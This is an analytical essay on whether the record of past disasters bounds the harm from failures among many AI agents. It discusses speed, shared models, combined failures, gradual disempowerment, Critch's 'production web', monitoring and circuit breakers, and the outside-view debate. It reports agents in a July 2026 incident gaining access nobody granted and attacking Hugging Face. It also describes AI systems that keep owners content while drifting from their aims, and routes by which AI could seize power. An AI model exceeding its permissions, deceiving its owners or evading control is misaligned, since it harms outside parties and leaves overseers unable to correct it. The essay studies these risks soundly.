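In many past disasters, people had time to act and helped limit the harm. If a failure doubles in size every *d* hours and people need *t* hours to stop it, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) before they do. An epidemic that doubles every three days grows 128-fold during a delay of three weeks. A failure among agents that doubled every ten minutes would grow that much in 70 minutes, and within a day it would have reached everything it could reach. The harm would then depend on how much there was to lose. Past death tolls would be a poor guide to that harm because they reflect the effects of quarantines and ceasefires.

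Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, imagines an extreme case called a flash war. Two countries each build a system that monitors the other's weapons and automatically answers any attack with annihilation. One system malfunctions, and everyone dies. In a second version, officers read the warnings and launch the weapons themselves, with the same result. Speed is therefore only part of the problem, because a policy of answering threats with greater threats can turn an error into a war even when people make the decisions. But as Critch notes, a slower war would give people more chances to make peace.

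*AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best-known case for calm. It argues that few real tasks need superhuman speed. For those that do, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow automatic tools for the fast part, and people keep control of the whole system. The automatic five-second trading pause in the flash crash of 2010 is an example. But an automatic safeguard works only against the kind of failure it was designed for, which is why load shedding could not stop the Iberian blackout of 2025. The paper also leaves out military AI, where a fast failure could do the most harm.

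### Copies that work together

Agents that share a model may share its errors, but they may also coordinate more easily than people do. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) point out that agents can exchange information very quickly and that copies of one model may have fewer conflicting aims than a group of people. A coordinating agent can also deal with every member directly, without layers of managers. The researchers think that a group might reach general, human-level ability before any single agent does, and that people might not recognize this at once. In their example, one agent finds market news and company filings, another extracts the figures, a third analyses them, and a coordinator writes a financial report that none of them could have produced alone.

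AI agents can be copies of one another, unlike the members of any past army, company or mob. This is another reason the record of human conspiracies could understate what such agents might do.

Tomašev and colleagues also give a reason to expect more variety among agents. The most advanced models cost too much for most jobs, so businesses will probably use many cheaper, specialized agents. These agents may still share a fault if companies build them on the same model. Competing brands of corn shared a fault in 1970, though most of that year's crop survived. A shared model raises the number of agents that can fail together, but the harm from each failure depends on what the agents control.

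### Several failures at once

*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) considers what could happen if AI caused many harms in the same period, such as cyberattacks, disinformation, accidents and unemployment. These harms need not come from interactions among agents, but the reasoning applies to those that do. Some harms weaken a society's ability to deal with the rest. Rising inequality can lead to unrest and a weaker state, while the rich may see little reason to act because they can buy protection. Disinformation makes it harder for people to agree on what is wrong. Emergencies also use up staff and money. In Britain, COVID-19 left hospitals with little spare capacity at its peaks.

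A shortage of repairers can make simultaneous failures much more harmful than separate ones. Suppose there is one team, which can fix one failure a day, and each failure does 10 units of harm a day until it is fixed. Five failures a month apart do 50 units of harm in total. If all five begin together, they last one, two, three, four and five days, and do 150 units. In general, *n* simultaneous failures do (*n* + 1)/2 times as much harm as *n* separate ones, even if they don't make one another worse in any other way.

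Bales describes three routes from such a crisis to a permanent catastrophe. A few people or states could gain lasting control. Societies could hand so many decisions to competing AI systems that nobody could take those decisions back. Or AI systems could seize power from a society too weak to resist. Bales calls these routes speculative and claims only that they deserve study.

The analysis deliberately focuses on interactions that make matters worse. Other interactions can help, such as when a dramatic accident leads to careful regulation. One failure can also interrupt another, as when OpenAI's agents lost their first message board because of an overload in July.

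Some of the worst disasters on record were already combinations of several problems. The 1918 influenza spread during a world war, and the Irish famine combined a crop disease with poverty and inadequate relief. Bales's argument therefore changes little for epidemics and wars, but it matters more for blackouts, because the largest ones struck countries that were otherwise working normally.

### Systems that people cannot do without

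In all past disasters, economies, armies and governments needed people, which limited the harm. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that even abhorrent regimes relied on human labour, which gave people some influence and made the regimes collapse eventually if they failed to meet basic needs. In the United States, about 60 percent of national output still goes to pay for labour. If AI did most of the work, companies would need people less, and a state funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies could also use their profits to win political and public support for replacing more workers. Kulveit and colleagues think humanity could permanently lose its influence this way, and perhaps die out, without any sudden jump in what AI can do.

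Critch tells a similar story about a "production web". Companies adopt software that does their managers' jobs, and those that hold back lose business. The most automated companies trade with one another until they need nothing from anyone else. Customers get cheap goods, so it is hard to prove in court that the companies are doing harm. By the time people realize that the companies' goals conflict with human survival, people depend on the companies too much to stop them. The companies then use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need and machines don't.

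The production web story ends the same way if engineers lose their jobs before managers do, or if banks automate instead of falling behind. Competition drives the process, whichever company takes each step. Critch compares it to a group walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one walker, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Similarly, correcting or shutting down one company would not stop the production web.

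In the discussion under Critch's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano objected that the story requires AI systems that already fail their owners. A company whose AI served its shareholders would also automate and grow, but it would spend the proceeds on things the shareholders wanted, including food and air. Critch replied that each board would tell its automated chief executive to stop consulting it, because consultation slowed the company down, while wishing that other boards would stop doing the same. Christiano answered that a system that keeps its owners content while drifting away from what they want is a standard example of a misaligned system.

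Christiano and Critch also disagreed about how strong competition would be. Christiano supposed that people on average reinvest 99 percent of their income while one group reinvests 95 percent. He estimated that the group's share of the world's wealth would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. If the growth rate of wealth is proportional to the share reinvested, the loss is smaller, 1 − 10,000^(−4/99), or about 31 percent. Keeping people safe and comfortable would then be a small handicap. Critch was more worried about the early years, when a small advantage might be enough to threaten rivals and make them copy it. In 2021 he put the chance of human extinction this century through such a race between cultures at 10 percent or more.

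The production web is a possible form of emergent collective failure, but Critch does not show that agents that served their owners well would produce it. If Christiano is right, tests of single systems could reveal much of the danger, provided they ran long enough to detect a slow drift.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticizes Kulveit and colleagues for counting only the feedback that makes disempowerment worse. People who see their influence shrinking may organize against it, and may begin early because they respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened. But Jedlička also argues that the expectation of advanced AI could itself cause a major social conflict, so resistance might replace a slow decline with a sudden crisis.

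A milder form of the argument from dependence applies even if people never lose control of the world. Once a hospital's staff no longer know how to work without the agents, an outage does more harm than the same outage would have done before. Of the four reasons to expect unprecedented harm, this one relies least on speculation about what future AI will be able to do.

### Brakes that older disasters lacked

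Failures among AI agents might be easier to stop and reverse than a precedent such as the Black Death. Owners can pause agents, log their actions, recover deleted files and correct every copy of a model with one update. Narayanan and Kapoor list many such controls, including circuit breakers that stop a system when it passes a set limit, and designs that let people reverse its actions. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit, describes automated monitoring that halts an agent or calls in a person while the agent is still working.

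These controls help only if someone uses them in time. OpenAI had records of what its agents did in July 2026 but did not notice the attack on Hugging Face until it was over. The attack did no major damage, but *'Warning shots' for AI*, published by the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, warns that future attacks could do far more.

Dependence also makes people slower to use the off switch. Suppose stopping the agents that run a payment system costs 100 an hour, and letting a real failure continue costs 500 an hour. Stopping them is worthwhile if the chance of a real failure is above 20 percent. If people come to rely on the system so heavily that stopping it costs 400 an hour, the chance has to be above 80 percent.

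The ability to undo damage is a good reason to expect many failures among AI agents to be milder than epidemics or wars, as long as the damage stays inside computers. A backup can restore files, but it can't make a leaked secret private again or revive a patient who has died.

Most agents can also do little without approval. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend giving each system only the access it needs, and expect organizations to extend it slowly. A robot that stole paperclips because its owner wanted them quickly would fail long before anyone trusted it with anything important. Companies also have commercial reasons for caution. Among four developers of self-driving cars, Waymo had the best safety results and did well in the market, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit.

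Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the market did not punish careless social media companies, because harm was hard to trace to any one product and regulators were slow to act. Failures among many agents with different owners would probably be hard to trace too, so the market may not punish careless owners.

Narrow permissions can also combine into broad ones. If one agent can read customer records and another can send email, together they can leak the records. Twenty agents, each with a different permission, form 190 such pairs. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a similar problem with a single model, which may write a persuasive email when it has no information that its user is planning a fraud. In July the agents went further and gained access that nobody had given them. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that controls such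 as narrow permissions are not enough for advanced AI unless the systems' own goals are also safe.

AI could prevent some disasters by helping people to cooperate. One commenter on Critch's post argued that governments with honest and capable AI advisers would learn of a coming catastrophe in time, and that the leading powers are few enough to agree on how to stop it. Another imagined advisers that sincerely overrate their own judgement and persuade leaders to adopt hair-trigger threats. Even skilful cooperation reduces harm only if it takes account of the people at risk. In July, for example, OpenAI's agents cooperated well but harmed Hugging Face.

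### The dispute over the "outside view"

Forecasters take the "outside view" when they set aside the details of a case and ask how a group of similar cases, called a reference class, turned out. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who now works at the AI Futures Project, once urged people to do this much more often. In *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), he argues that the term now covers too much, including extrapolated trends, deference to experts and the feeling that an idea is too strange to be true. He guesses that only about a fifth of its uses involve a reference class, and thinks the others get credibility they haven't earned. He writes that an analogy is like a reference class with lower standards, since it may rest on few cases and weak similarities. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, had complained in 2010 that people used the phrase "outside view" to end discussions.

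Kokotajlo wants people to drop the term "outside view" and name the method they are using. A later review of his post objects that people also misuse words such as "truth" and "entropy", and that it is enough to ask what a speaker means. Either approach exposes the weakness in the argument from precedent. The 95 wars in Clauset's data are a reference class for the next war between states, but they are usually only an analogy for a failure among AI agents. An analogy can suggest what to measure, but it can't put a bound on such a failure.

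Narayanan and Kapoor agree that AI risk has no useful reference class, although they might seem to be natural supporters of the argument from precedent. They instead base their policy on resilience, meaning measures that help people cope with unexpected events. Their essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) answers a critic who accepts that AI's economic effects have looked normal so far but considers its risks abnormal. They again prefer resilience to extraordinary restrictions, but acknowledge that governments have been reluctant to invest in it.

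Rival reference classes can be useful even if they don't supply a bound because, as Freitas-Groff argued, they show what a person has to believe to reach a given estimate. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is very unlikely has to explain why the more alarming classes don't apply, and someone who expects one has to explain why the reassuring classes don't.

If we dismiss every precedent because AI is different, and every practical obstacle because a clever enough system would find a way around it, then no observation could count against the claim. Some comparisons also fit reasonably well. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) classifies the July attack as a "normal accident", the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for failures that are bound to happen eventually in complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another.

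People who expect AI to remain an ordinary technology also need to make claims that could prove wrong. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor observe that opposing worldviews can each seem obviously true to those who hold them. But they have made some testable predictions, including that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply, argues that some of their predictions about forecasting and persuasion have already failed or soon will. Such failures would weaken their view of AI's limits, but would not show whether monitoring and circuit breakers work.

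The arguments about groups of agents can be tested more directly.

| Argument | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Agents act too fast | Most damage happens before anyone can halt them | Halts regularly come before most of the damage |
| Many agents share a model | Agents with different owners and tasks fail on the same input | Different tasks and instructions keep most of them working |
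| Failures combine | Overlapping failures do more harm than similar separate ones | They do no more harm |
| People depend on agents | Services stop when owners switch the agents off | Staff can take over |
| Owners can stop agents and undo damage | Unannounced drills succeed quickly | Agents keep running, or backups can't repair the harm |
| Agents have few permissions | Connected agents can reach little more than each can alone | Groups reach systems that nobody opened to them |
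| AI improves cooperation | Rivals reach agreements that also protect outsiders | They agree at outsiders' expense |

The July attack is evidence against relying on narrow permissions, although the agents ran without their usual safeguards. It only weakly supports the argument from speed, because the attack lasted days and the main delay was in noticing it. A hospital or a bank could test its dependence on agents without waiting for a disaster, by switching them off for an afternoon, with staff standing by, and seeing which services stop.
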